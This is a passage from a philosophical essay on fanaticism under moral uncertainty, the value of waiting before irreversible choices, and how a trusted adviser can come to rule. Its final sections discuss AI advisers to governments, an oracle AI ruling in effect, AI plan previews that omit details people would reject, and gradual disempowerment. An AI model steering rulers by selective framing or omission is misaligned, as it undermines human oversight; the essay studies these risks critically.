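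A rule of ignoring small probabilities doesn't clearly apply here, because only the difference that one donor makes is tiny, as with one vote in Tarsney's election. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question often put the total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. Donors who all ignored their own small differences would neglect a large combined effect. A billion donors who each reduced the risk by one in a trillion would together reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. If the danger is extinction within the lifetime of people now alive, that reduction would save an expected 8 million of them, without counting anyone in the future.

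The weakest input is the assumed reduction in extinction risk. No one can measure a change of 10⁻²⁰ in that risk, or tell whether a given donation would raise or lower it. Suppose you think a donation has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49.9% chance of raising it by as much. The expected reduction is then 2 × 10⁻²³, which is worth 2 × 10²⁷ lives by Bostrom's second calculation. If you reverse the percentages, the expected harm is just as large. Whether the donation looks good or bad therefore depends on a difference in probability too small for anyone to defend. The same problem arose with the guesses about endless utopia and endless misery.

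This is much less of a problem for work whose effects we can trace. Tracking asteroids or improving the detection of new diseases may reduce the risk by far more than 10⁻²⁰, and we can explain how. Such work would also protect people in the next few decades, so the case for it doesn't depend on 10⁵² future lives.

Bostrom proposes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls this a rule of thumb at best, because morality has other aims. If those aims are further goods to add to the total, 10³⁰ lives will outweigh them whenever they conflict with reducing the risk. They can limit what we do for the future only if they work differently, for example as constraints that hold however many lives are at stake.

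## Moral uncertainty: how a theory one hardly believes can decide everything

Someone who believes in moral constraints can refuse to kill for a utopia, while someone who only adds up good and bad may have to agree to it. Many people are unsure which view is right, and more facts about the plan would not remove their doubt, because it is about morality. MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* gives the example of Michael, who has £20 to spend on a restaurant meal or on four bednets that would protect eight children from malaria. Michael may know exactly what the bednets would do and still not know whether he is obliged to buy them.

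### Weighing theories by credence

The simplest policy for someone in Michael's position is to follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. Its weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that a person who thinks eating meat is probably fine, but possibly a grave wrong, has a good reason to give up a slightly tastier meal. Drivers who don't expect to crash wear seat belts for the same kind of reason.

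A method that takes the stakes into account treats doubt about morality like doubt about the facts. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. To find an act's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results:

EC(act) = credence in theory 1 × score on theory 1 + credence in theory 2 × score on theory 2 + …

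Makins applies this to a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which scores giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to relatives at 10. They have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, which scores the charity at 40 and the relatives at 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should therefore give to the charity, even though they think the family-first theory is more likely to be true. This seems reasonable, because they would lose much more by wrongly ignoring the impartial theory than by wrongly ignoring the other one.

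### A robot in a burning building

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with more lopsided credences. A firefighting robot reaches a hallway about five minutes ahead of the human firefighters. Through an open door on the right, it detects a collapsed person who will die unless it holds back the flames. Four residents may be behind a closed door on the left, but there is a 50% chance that they have already escaped. The robot has time for only one room.

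The robot's designers have given it two moral theories. On the utilitarian theory, the left room is better, because the robot can expect to save two people there and only one on the right. On the deontological theory, the robot has a very strong duty to save a person it knows to be in immediate danger.

| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Deontological theory (credence 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
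| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The expected choiceworthiness of each room is

Left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

Right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

so the robot goes right. Many human firefighters would also save the person they could see, so the choice itself is not absurd. What troubles Szabo and colleagues is that the theory with 99% of the credence made no difference. The utilitarian scores differ by 1 and the deontological scores by 9,000, so the deontological theory settles the matter at any credence above 1 in 9,001.

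### Replacing the duty with a utopia

Suppose a government is considering a plan that would kill a million people and would certainly create an endless happy society that would otherwise never exist. On the theory it finds most credible, only the people alive now matter. The government also gives 1% credence to a theory on which every happy life adds to the good and the endless society therefore has infinite value.

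| | Only present people matter (0.99) | All happy lives count (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | −1,000,000 | ∞ |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The plan's expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × ∞, which is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the credence in the second theory were one in a trillion. In the robot's case, the minority theory stopped determining the choice once the credence in it was low enough, but here it determines the choice at any credence above zero. A government that was almost certain that only living people mattered would still have to kill a million of them.

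The same doubt can also work against the utopian. Suppose the government gives another 1% to a theory on which killing the innocent is infinitely wrong, as someone who accepts an absolute constraint might hold. The plan's expected choiceworthiness is then

0.98 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞),

which is undefined. Lowering the credence in the constraint to one in a billion changes nothing. The utopian can't appeal to the power of tiny credences without giving the same power to the opposing theory.

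MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, find that infinite values cause problems for every choice. In their main example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so it seems he must let the ten people die. In real life, however, Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, so both options score minus infinity. He should also have some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, which makes both scores undefined. The same is true of every option anyone faces, and the three philosophers admit that this "simply breaks" the method.

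Using infinite numbers of different sizes would make the sums defined again, but someone has to choose the sizes. If the utopia is worth ω and each killing counts as −ω, a million killings outweigh the utopia when the two theories have equal credence. If the killings together count as −ω, the theory with slightly more credence determines the decision. Neither theory gives a basis for choosing between these values. Baker (2024) concludes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that such repairs end the paralysis, but that whichever infinite theory outweighs the others still determines the decision.

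### Accepting the result, or ruling the theory out

Jacob Ross first raised this problem. According to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Ross's *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) offers two responses. One is to accept the conclusion, however strange it seems. The other is to say that the mistake was giving such an extreme theory more than an infinitesimal credence.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both responses. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help when the sums are undefined, because there is then no conclusion to accept. Giving absolute prohibitions only an infinitesimal credence would be overconfident, since serious philosophers, including Kant on some readings, have defended them.

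Their own main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, so a solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. A common solution for factual uncertainty is to hold that value is bounded, but moral uncertainty includes uncertainty about whether it is. Someone who is 99% confident that value is bounded still gives 1% credence to theories on which it isn't, and on those theories an endless utopia has infinite value. Holding that value is bounded therefore stops the utopian argument only for people who are certain of it.

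Baker instead considers limiting every theory's influence by converting its scores to a scale from −100 to 100. His curve hardly changes small scores but compresses very large ones, positive or negative, near the ends of the scale. In the government's original choice, the plan then scores about −100 on the theory that only present people matter and about 100 on the theory that all happy lives count. Its expected score is about 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 100 = −98, so the government should refrain.

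But killing 1,000 people or a billion also scores about −100 on this scale. If the government's credence in the utopian theory rose to 51%, the plan would score 2 and the government should carry it out, whether it killed 1,000 people or a billion.

We may also be unsure which scale is right. Suppose you are 99% confident in Baker's converted scores and 1% confident in the original ones. The original scores make the plan infinitely choiceworthy, so even 1% confidence in them is enough to make its expected choiceworthiness infinite, and the original problem returns. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues for fanaticism from uncertainty about how to treat risk. Baker's suggested solution is that one decision rule is correct and people ought to follow it even if they are unsure of it. This seems less arbitrary than it sounds, since anyone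 who weighs rules against each other has to use some rule to do so.

Makins starts instead from the person who has to choose. He would replace the score each theory gives an act with how much that person would want the act, all things considered, if the theory were true. Someone whose concern for morality is limited might want only so much of what the utopian theory recommends, even if it were true, and then a tiny credence in it would not control their choices. This does not restrain a revolutionary who would sincerely want the utopia above everything, and Makins accepts that such a person's choices may depend on a theory they barely believe. He is describing how to pursue one's ends consistently, and treats criticism of the ends themselves as a moral question.

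Ross has since returned to the subject with Horton in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025), which proposes that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some set of preferences that it is permissible to have. If it is permissible to care only moderately about creating happy people, this view could allow the government to refuse the plan. Whether it would also allow a government with stronger preferences to go ahead depends on which preferences are permissible, and that raises the dispute about constraints again.

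### Putting the theories on a common scale

The calculations so far assume that one unit means the same thing on every theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think such comparisons are possible, but point out that we can make them in more than one way. In Doug's case, we could assume that saving a life is equally important on both theories, which makes lying infinitely bad on the absolutist one. Or we could assume that a lie is equally bad on both. Saving lives is then infinitely less important on the absolutist theory than on the utilitarian one, and Doug should lie.

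They find the first comparison more natural but think Doug should give some credence to the second. They calculate that he should lie if his credence in the version of utilitarianism that uses the second comparison is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. With the figures they give for the case, 1/999 would be enough.

The same approach gives the government a reason to refuse. Suppose the utopia is worth one major unit on the theory that all happy lives count. On the first comparison, a present life is worth infinitely less than a major unit on both theories. On the second, a present life is worth one major unit on the theory that only present people matter, so the plan loses a million major units. The government has a 1% credence in gaining one major unit, for an expected gain of 0.01 major units. If it gives the second comparison a credence of more than one in a hundred million,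 the expected loss exceeds that gain and the plan is wrong.

The drawback is that the utopian can do the same. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that for any theory and any multiplier, there is another theory with the same structure and every score multiplied by that amount. So on some version of the utopian theory, the utopia is worth a trillion major units. Baker argues that we could hardly know this version to be false, because it agrees with the original about every case and every explanation. The verdict then depends on how quickly our credence falls as the multiplier rises, and it is hard to see what evidence could determine that rate.

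We could avoid comparing amounts by using only each theory's ranking of the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest this for absolutist theories, using a voting method called the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option earns points for every alternative ranked below it, weighted by our credence in that theory. With two options, the plan gets 0.01 points and refraining gets 0.99. Another method rescales each theory's scores to the same spread, so that theories with equal credence have equal influence.

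These methods lose the sensitivity to stakes that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. Baker imagines someone who divides their credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that recommends taking it easy. If the two theories' scores are given the same spread, this person has as much reason to spend money on bowling as on famine relief. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

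### Trimming the extremes

Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but change how the scores are combined. They note that an average is sensitive to extreme values, which is why statisticians often discard the highest and lowest figures or use the median. Their trimmed mean drops each act's highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. Their weighted median is the score with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below.

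To compare the rules, they call a rule fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and acts we start with, we could add new theories with a total credence of k or less that would settle the ranking on their own. If two theories with equal credence disagree by equal amounts, a third theory with 1% of the credence can reasonably break the tie. This doesn't make a rule fanatical, because the definition requires that new theories could settle the ranking from any starting point, not just a tie.

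| Rule | Score it gives an act | Robot's choice | What Szabo and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Average, weighted by credence | Right | Fanatical at every level above zero |
| Maximin | Lowest score on any theory | Right | Fanatical at every level above zero |
| Trimmed mean | Average without the extremes | Left, if the trim is 10% | Fanatical only above the trimmed share |
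| Median | Middle score | Left | Not fanatical at any level below one half |

Maximin forbids the government's plan if any theory scores it at minus infinity, however little credence we give that theory. A score of plus infinity on another theory has no effect. But if we move the zero point so that losing the utopia counts as an infinite harm, not carrying out the plan also scores minus infinity, and the prohibition no longer decides the matter.

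A 10% trim removes both the utopian theory and the absolute prohibition from the government's calculation, since each has only 1% of the credence. This leaves the theory that only present people matter, so the government refrains. If the utopian theory had 11% of the credence, it would remain after the trim and its infinite score would decide the government's choice. Some utopian theories would also remain if there were twelve of them with 1% each, since the trim would remove only ten.

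The median removes this danger, but it can ignore a minority view however high the stakes. Suppose you have 51% credence in a theory on which building a dam is slightly better than not building it, and 49% in a theory on which building it would be an atrocity. Under the median, you should build the dam. Szabo and colleagues recognize this drawback, and think moderate trimming is probably the best compromise between ignoring credences and ignoring stakes.

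### Bargaining between theories

Another approach is to imagine representatives of each theory negotiating. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to trade.

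*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the parliament with a market. Each representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in their theory, and may spend or trade it. When a decision can't be divided, each representative gets a chance of making it in proportion to that credence. If both sides can gain from a deal, they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed.

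Suppose the government has to decide whether to kill its opponents and how to spend its budget. The utopian's representative, with 1% of the credence, values killing the opponents at 1 unit and spending the whole budget on long-term research at 10 units. The other representative, with 99%, values sparing the opponents at 10 units and spending the whole budget on present needs at 1 unit.

Without a deal, the utopian's representative has a 1% chance of ordering the killing and controls 1% of the budget, which is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.11 units to that side. The other representative's position is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.89. If they agree to spare the opponents and give a share x of the budget to research, the utopian's side gains 10x − 0.11 and the other gains 0.11 − x. The product of these gains is greatest when x is about 6%. The utopian's representative therefore gives up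 the chance of ordering the killing for six times as much research money.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that their method resists fanaticism because every representative has to find the deal acceptable. They also show that raising the stakes of a theory doesn't give it more influence. Multiplying all of one side's numbers by a trillion multiplies every product of gains by the same amount, so the ranking of deals stays the same. If research and killing matter to the utopian only because they raise the chance of an infinite utopia, then only the ratio between the two increases affects the deal, and the infinite value has no effect.

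The deal depends on the two sides caring about different things. If the utopian's representative valued the killing at 10 and the research at 1, any gain for one side would be a loss for the other, so they could make no deal. The government would then have a 1% chance of carrying out a massacre that it is 99% sure is monstrous. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether such lotteries are acceptable. They also offer a version in which the decision-maker takes whichever option has the best chance of winning. This prevents the massacre, but, like the median, it can let theories with a bare majority of credence override one on which far more is at stake.

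Another difficulty is how to divide up decisions. If the government decides the fate of its opponents in one meeting and its budget in another, with no link between them, no bargain is possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should consider together everything they can decide now. That seems sensible for one person, but a government could prevent a bargain by putting the two questions on separate agendas.

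Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied an earlier model of this kind in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In an earlier abstract, they tentatively judged expected choiceworthiness superior to bargaining. In the published abstract, they leave the question open, because one version of expected choiceworthiness also does many of the things they hoped bargaining would do.

I find bargaining the most attractive of these remedies, since it gives a minority theory some influence without letting it dominate by assigning enormous values. But the remedies are meant for theories that a person hardly believes. A revolutionary with 90% credence in the utopian theory would still carry out the killing under the median, and usually under bargaining too.

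### Whether the perfect world would be good

Even that revolutionary also has reason to doubt whether the promised world would be good. They may be certain that constraints are a mistake and that the plan will produce exactly the society it describes, yet be wrong about that society's value. Its citizens might be content but incapable of friendship, or might have lost a kind of freedom whose importance no one had noticed.

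Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, with anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is a grave wrong, however happy they are. An endless succession of happy generations is infinitely good according to total utilitarianism and could be infinitely bad according to anti-natalism.

Suppose a society would last forever once founded and could never be changed. The planners think there is a 60% chance that it would be worth 1 unit a year and a 40% chance that it would be worth −1. In Ord's arithmetic, founding it now has an expected value of 0.6ω − 0.4ω = 0.2ω.

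Suppose they could wait a century, learn whether the society would be good, and found it only if it would. Waiting would be worth about 0.6ω, three times as much as acting now. Even if their later judgment were right only 80% of the time, they would found a good society with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Waiting would then be worth about 0.4ω, still twice as much as acting now.

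Waiting is valuable here because the planners can still found the society later, but they cannot undo founding it. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice option value. It exists only if the planners might learn something that would change their minds. In this example, a judgment that was right 60% of the time or less would be worthless, because even a negative verdict would leave them thinking the society was more likely good than bad.

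The essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a similar policy for individuals, called deferring to moral reflection. People who follow it give less weight to their present intuitions and defer to the values they would hold if they were perfectly wise and informed. No society will become perfectly wise and informed, but one that keeps its critics alive and its institutions open to change can get closer. A utopian who wants to benefit from later reflection therefore has a reason not to kill or silence the people most likely to notice a mistake.

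A society could also try out part of the design, perhaps in a single city for thirty years, with its citizens free to leave. The planners would learn more from this than from theory alone, although people who grew up there might approve of it only because they had known nothing else.

### What waiting costs

The obvious reply is that if the promised society would be good, waiting a century would mean losing a century of it, and nearly all of the 8 billion people now alive would die before it began. Bostrom wrote in 2003 about the opportunity cost of delaying technological development, and postponing any good future has the same kind of opportunity cost.

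If the society would last forever, those lost years are a finite loss, so in Ord's arithmetic they can't outweigh a gain of 0.2ω. Waiting can also be better when the future is finite. If the society would end 1,000 years from now, no matter when it began, founding it now would be worth 200 units. Waiting a century for a judgment that was right 80% of the time would be worth 0.4 × 900 = 360 units, ignoring what happens during the wait.

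The more serious problem is that the opportunity might disappear, because humanity dies out or someone else imposes a permanent order first. Suppose the risk of this is the same every year, and the planners need a century to reach a judgment with an 80% chance of being right.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Chance that it survives a century | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
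| 0.1% | 90% | 0.36ω | 0.2ω |
| 0.7% | 50% | 0.2ω | 0.2ω |
| 1% | 37% | 0.15ω | 0.2ω |

If the risk is 1% a year, the planners should act now, despite a 40% chance that they are founding something terrible. They could instead wait for a shorter time, or work on reducing the risk while they wait. But revolutionaries often believe that now is their only chance, and those who do will see little value in keeping their options open.

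People who believe in waiting can also become dangerous. Suppose a rival movement is about to found this society irreversibly, and stopping it would preserve the option of deciding in a century. At the lowest risk in the table, stopping it would be worth 0.16ω, which outweighs any finite number of deaths. If expected value alone decides, a government could justify massacring the movement to give humanity more time to think.

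## The trusted adviser who comes to rule

A government might put off founding a utopia to think it through first. If the questions were hard enough, its members might leave them to an adviser whose judgment they trusted more than their own, and do whatever the adviser recommended. They would still hold office, but the adviser would in effect decide what the government did.

The claim is that if those in power always act on an adviser's word, the adviser decides what is done, whoever holds the title. This holds only if they would also have followed advice that the adviser never gave. Suppose a president follows all 100 recommendations that an adviser makes in a year. She may have studied each one and agreed with it, and would have refused a bad one. Or she may have signed them all unread, and would have signed the opposite just as readily. The adviser rules only in the second case, although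 the record is the same in both.

### Plato's private citizen

In the *Statesman*, a dialogue in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1925), a visitor to Athens asks what makes someone a king. He says that if a private person can advise a public physician, we call that person's skill by the same name as the physician's. Likewise, a private person wise enough to advise a king has the knowledge the king ought to have. The visitor concludes that we may rightly call such a person kingly, as far as skill goes, whether they rule or not (259a–b).

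The argument shows that a title doesn't bring knowledge with it, but leaves open whether knowledge brings power. A doctor may know exactly which medicine a patient needs and still be unable to make the patient take it. A trusted adviser's knowledge affects what the state does only because the king is in the habit of doing as the adviser says.

A little later, the visitor separates people who only judge, such as a mathematician who stops once he has a result, from people who command, such as an architect who works out what to build and then directs the workmen. He puts kings with the architects. Heralds also give orders, but these come from someone else, so the visitor compares heralds to shopkeepers who resell what other people have made. By this comparison, a king who passes on whatever his adviser recommends is a herald for the adviser's orders.

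Fisher (2022), in *Statecraft and Self-Government*, argues that the dialogue later abandons these early classifications. Fisher draws the main lesson from a myth about an age when divine spirits herded humans like animals and supplied everything they needed. No one worked or fought, and there were no constitutions. That age is over, and people who want a ruler to look after them in the same way are treating themselves as sheep. On Fisher's reading, the true statesman therefore does not run the city's affairs. He makes laws that teach the citizens true opinions about what is just and good, and they govern themselves.

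This picture of how an adviser might help a people is attractive. But an adviser who shapes everyone's beliefs about the good may have more influence over a city than a king who gives orders, because the citizens will then choose what the adviser would have chosen for them.

### Counsel and command

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli says that an unwise prince cannot be well advised unless he happens to have left everything to a single, very prudent man. Such a prince might be well governed, but that man would soon take the state from him.

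Machiavelli predicts that an adviser whom the prince always obeys will go on to take the title, and history offers examples for and against this. Pippin the Short, who ran the Frankish kingdom for a king with little power, deposed him in 751 and took the crown. But Cardinal Richelieu dominated the French government for eighteen years and was still a minister when he died. The claim about advice doesn't depend on which outcome is more common, because an adviser whom the prince always obeys is already governing.

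In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguishes command from counsel. Someone who commands gives no reason except their own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons drawn from the listener's own good. Hobbes says that no one can be obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. But if they promise to follow it, the counsel becomes a command. On this account, a cabinet that bound itself in advance to carry out every recommendation from an adviser would be under that adviser's command.

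Habit can have the same effect without a promise. A ruler who has stopped asking for reasons, or can no longer follow them, hears only the instruction. Hobbes's point about harm also applies less to rulers, because their mistakes mainly harm other people. An adviser can therefore argue that a ruler, unlike a private person, has a duty to obey good advice.

Hobbes holds the ruler responsible for what follows from counsel, because whoever asks for counsel is its author. A British court took a different approach in 2019. The Queen had suspended Parliament for about five weeks on the advice of Boris Johnson, then prime minister, during the dispute over leaving the European Union. Hale and Reed (2019), in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister*, noted that no one in the case had suggested she was free to refuse, and they expressed no view on the matter. But they said this situation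 made the prime minister "the only person with power" to take Parliament's interests into account. The court held that his advice was unlawful and that the suspension had no effect. Although the order was formally the Queen's, the judges examined Johnson's reasons for advising it.

### When advice amounts to rule

An adviser comes closest to ruling when those in power regularly follow the advice, cannot check it, hear no rival view, and let the adviser choose which questions they consider.

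Following advice regularly is often just good sense. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. With probability E, the superior learns how good the projects are and picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and recommends his own favourite. His favourite is worth α × B to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her own research, she can expect

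E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose a president has time to study 5 of every 100 decisions, and her adviser is well informed about all of them. If α is 0.9 and she approves the other 95 recommendations unread, she can expect 0.05B + 0.95 × 0.9B, or 0.905B. If she refused those 95, she could expect only 0.05B, because in the model an uninformed superior does best to start no project. She therefore approves them, and would do so even if α were only 0.1, since she could still expect 0.145B.

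The president keeps the right to overrule her adviser in all 100 cases, but the adviser has real authority in 95 of them. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor weak. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent deadlines increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in most governments.

In the model, the adviser's favourite project is at least somewhat good for the superior on average. This assumption is reasonable for a manager who favours projects that will help his career. It fails for an adviser who would accept any finite cost for a utopia, because that adviser's favourite project might be a catastrophe for everyone alive.

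A ruler can check an adviser's harvest forecast within a year. But even thirty years of correct harvest forecasts give the adviser no track record on utopias, because no one can check a forecast of an endless utopia.

When rulers can't check advice themselves, they can ask someone else. Machiavelli's wise prince chooses several wise men, lets only them speak freely to him, questions them about everything and then makes up his own mind. Hobbes recommends hearing advisers separately, because in an assembly some are carried away by an eloquent speaker and others are afraid to contradict the rest. Machiavelli doubts that having several advisers will help a prince who is not wise himself, since each will pursue his own interests and the prince won't know how to reconcile their advice. But when advisers disagree, even a foolish prince can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

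Suppose two advisers each get one in ten yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 questions in 100 and are both wrong on only one. Their disagreement therefore warns the ruler in 18 of the 19 cases where at least one of them is wrong. If they rely on the same source and always make the same mistakes, they are both wrong on 10 questions in 100 and never disagree. The second adviser then makes the ruler more confident but doesn't improve the advice.

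This matters for governments that use AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched a system of 32 specialized AI advisers. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, and base their recommendations on an approved set of sources. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with help from these tools. If each adviser specializes in a different area, the Cabinet will get few second opinions. The advisers can also all make the same mistake because they share sources, and whoever approves those sources influences their recommendations.

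An adviser who gives only honest answers can still steer a ruler by choosing which questions to raise. Suppose a ruler would prefer peaceful reform to any revolution. If the adviser only raises the question of which of two revolutions would kill fewer people, every answer may be true and the ruler will still end up with a revolution. Machiavelli's prince avoids this by taking advice only on matters he has raised himself, but then no one can warn him of a danger he hasn't thought of.

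### What a seldom-used veto is worth

Rulers who nearly always follow advice may still keep the right to refuse it. The American statesman Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist Papers No. 73* (1788), answered critics who thought a president's veto would be useless because presidents would rarely dare to use it. He replied that presidents would still use it sometimes, and that fear of a veto would often stop legislators from trying something they knew to be wrong. He called this effect "silent and unperceived, though forcible". Hamilton also pointed out that the person with the veto does not have to be wiser than the people whose proposals they review, because those people sometimes make mistakes and a second reviewer is unlikely to share the same bad motive at the same moment.

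A simple calculation shows how a veto can work without anyone using it. Suppose an adviser would gain 10 units by getting a self-serving plan past the ruler, but would lose 100 units if the ruler noticed, vetoed the plan and dismissed the adviser. If q is the chance that the ruler notices, the adviser can expect

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q,

which is negative when q is above 1/11. A ruler who would notice one such plan in ten could therefore keep this adviser honest, and might never have to veto anything.

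The veto is useless if the ruler can never tell when to use it, or if the adviser knows that the ruler will always give way. The parties in the 2019 case treated the Queen's position in the second way. The remaining check was the court, which could examine the advice and undo its effects even though the Queen had not refused it. Rulers who can't check an adviser may still be able to protect themselves by letting someone else do it.

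### Oracles and sovereigns

Bostrom drew a similar distinction between advising and ruling for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. An oracle would direct policy as fully as a sovereign if a government asked it every morning what to do and always did it, even though an oracle sounds the safest of the three because people decide whether to act on its answers. Bostrom held that each type could more or less do what the others do.

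One safeguard is a preview, in which the AI describes what it will do before doing it. The guide points out that the future is too big and complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to choose what to mention. If it has misunderstood what people value, it won't know which details would horrify them and may leave those out, so people may approve a disastrous plan.

People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies and governments will face pressure to hand decisions to AI as it becomes better and faster than people at making them, because those that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. States that live on taxes from AI profits will also have less reason to listen to their citizens. These forecasts depend on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. The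 point about speed is less speculative, since checking every recommendation slows a minister down.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users called the assistant "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

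In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of positive ratings than average. People's satisfaction with an adviser is therefore a poor test of whether they are still using their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Their data come from consumers and so show little about how often officials hand over decisions.

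### How far to defer, and who has the right to rule

If an adviser really is more reliable than the ruler, ignoring the advice is also a mistake. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two ways of deferring to an AI that outperforms human experts. On the first, its answer replaces the user's own reasons, because mixing in the views of someone less reliable risks making the result less accurate. On the second, which Lange prefers, its answer is a weighty reason that users add to their own. They still defer by default, but hold back in any of four situations:

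- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the AI has probably not considered.

By these rules, a ruler should not simply defer to an adviser about an infinitely valuable utopia, however good the adviser's record in medicine or economics, because no one has proved reliable about such utopias. This seems a useful protection, but it works only if the ruler notices that the advice concerns a utopia. An adviser could recommend a long series of measures that each look like ordinary economic policy, without mentioning the utopia they are meant to bring about.

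Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that safeguards which normally work independently start to fail together when an adviser is far more capable than everyone else. A legislature can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take back its powers. If the gap is large enough, the adviser understands the legislature much better than the legislature understands the adviser. Holding the adviser to account, contesting its decisions and correcting its mistakes all depend on understanding what it is doing, so losing that understanding weakens all three at once. Rost thinks better institutions might still limit the matters an AI can decide, but that other parts of the problem need new political theory.

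Even perfect advice would not give the adviser a right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring legitimate authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". Plato's visitor comes close to this fallacy when he calls the wise adviser kingly, though he is referring only to the adviser's skill.

For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A wise adviser could pass this test, but people could know that only by judging its record. Philip Pettit's test is harder to pass, because he thinks people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, people are not free if their rulers obey an adviser that no one can control, however good the advice is.

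Trust may still grow as control weakens. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox", in which people trust an AI most on matters so complex that no one can verify its decisions. On such matters, an AI optimizing a stated goal seems more objective than an official using personal judgment. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), governments gain legitimacy when voters elect them, companies when customers buy from them, and AI when people delegate their judgment to it. Each act of delegation to AI can therefore seem to justify the next.

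Administrative law offers a partial remedy. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that government agencies already know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals. The law governs what a legislature may delegate and what procedures an agency must follow. A judge who knows little chemistry can still check whether an environmental agency gave reasons and considered objections. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls for justifications, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration, and warns that without them algorithms produce "governance by no one". These procedures probably work best when the adviser is only moderately more able than the judge, since a sufficiently able adviser could write reasons that satisfy any judge.

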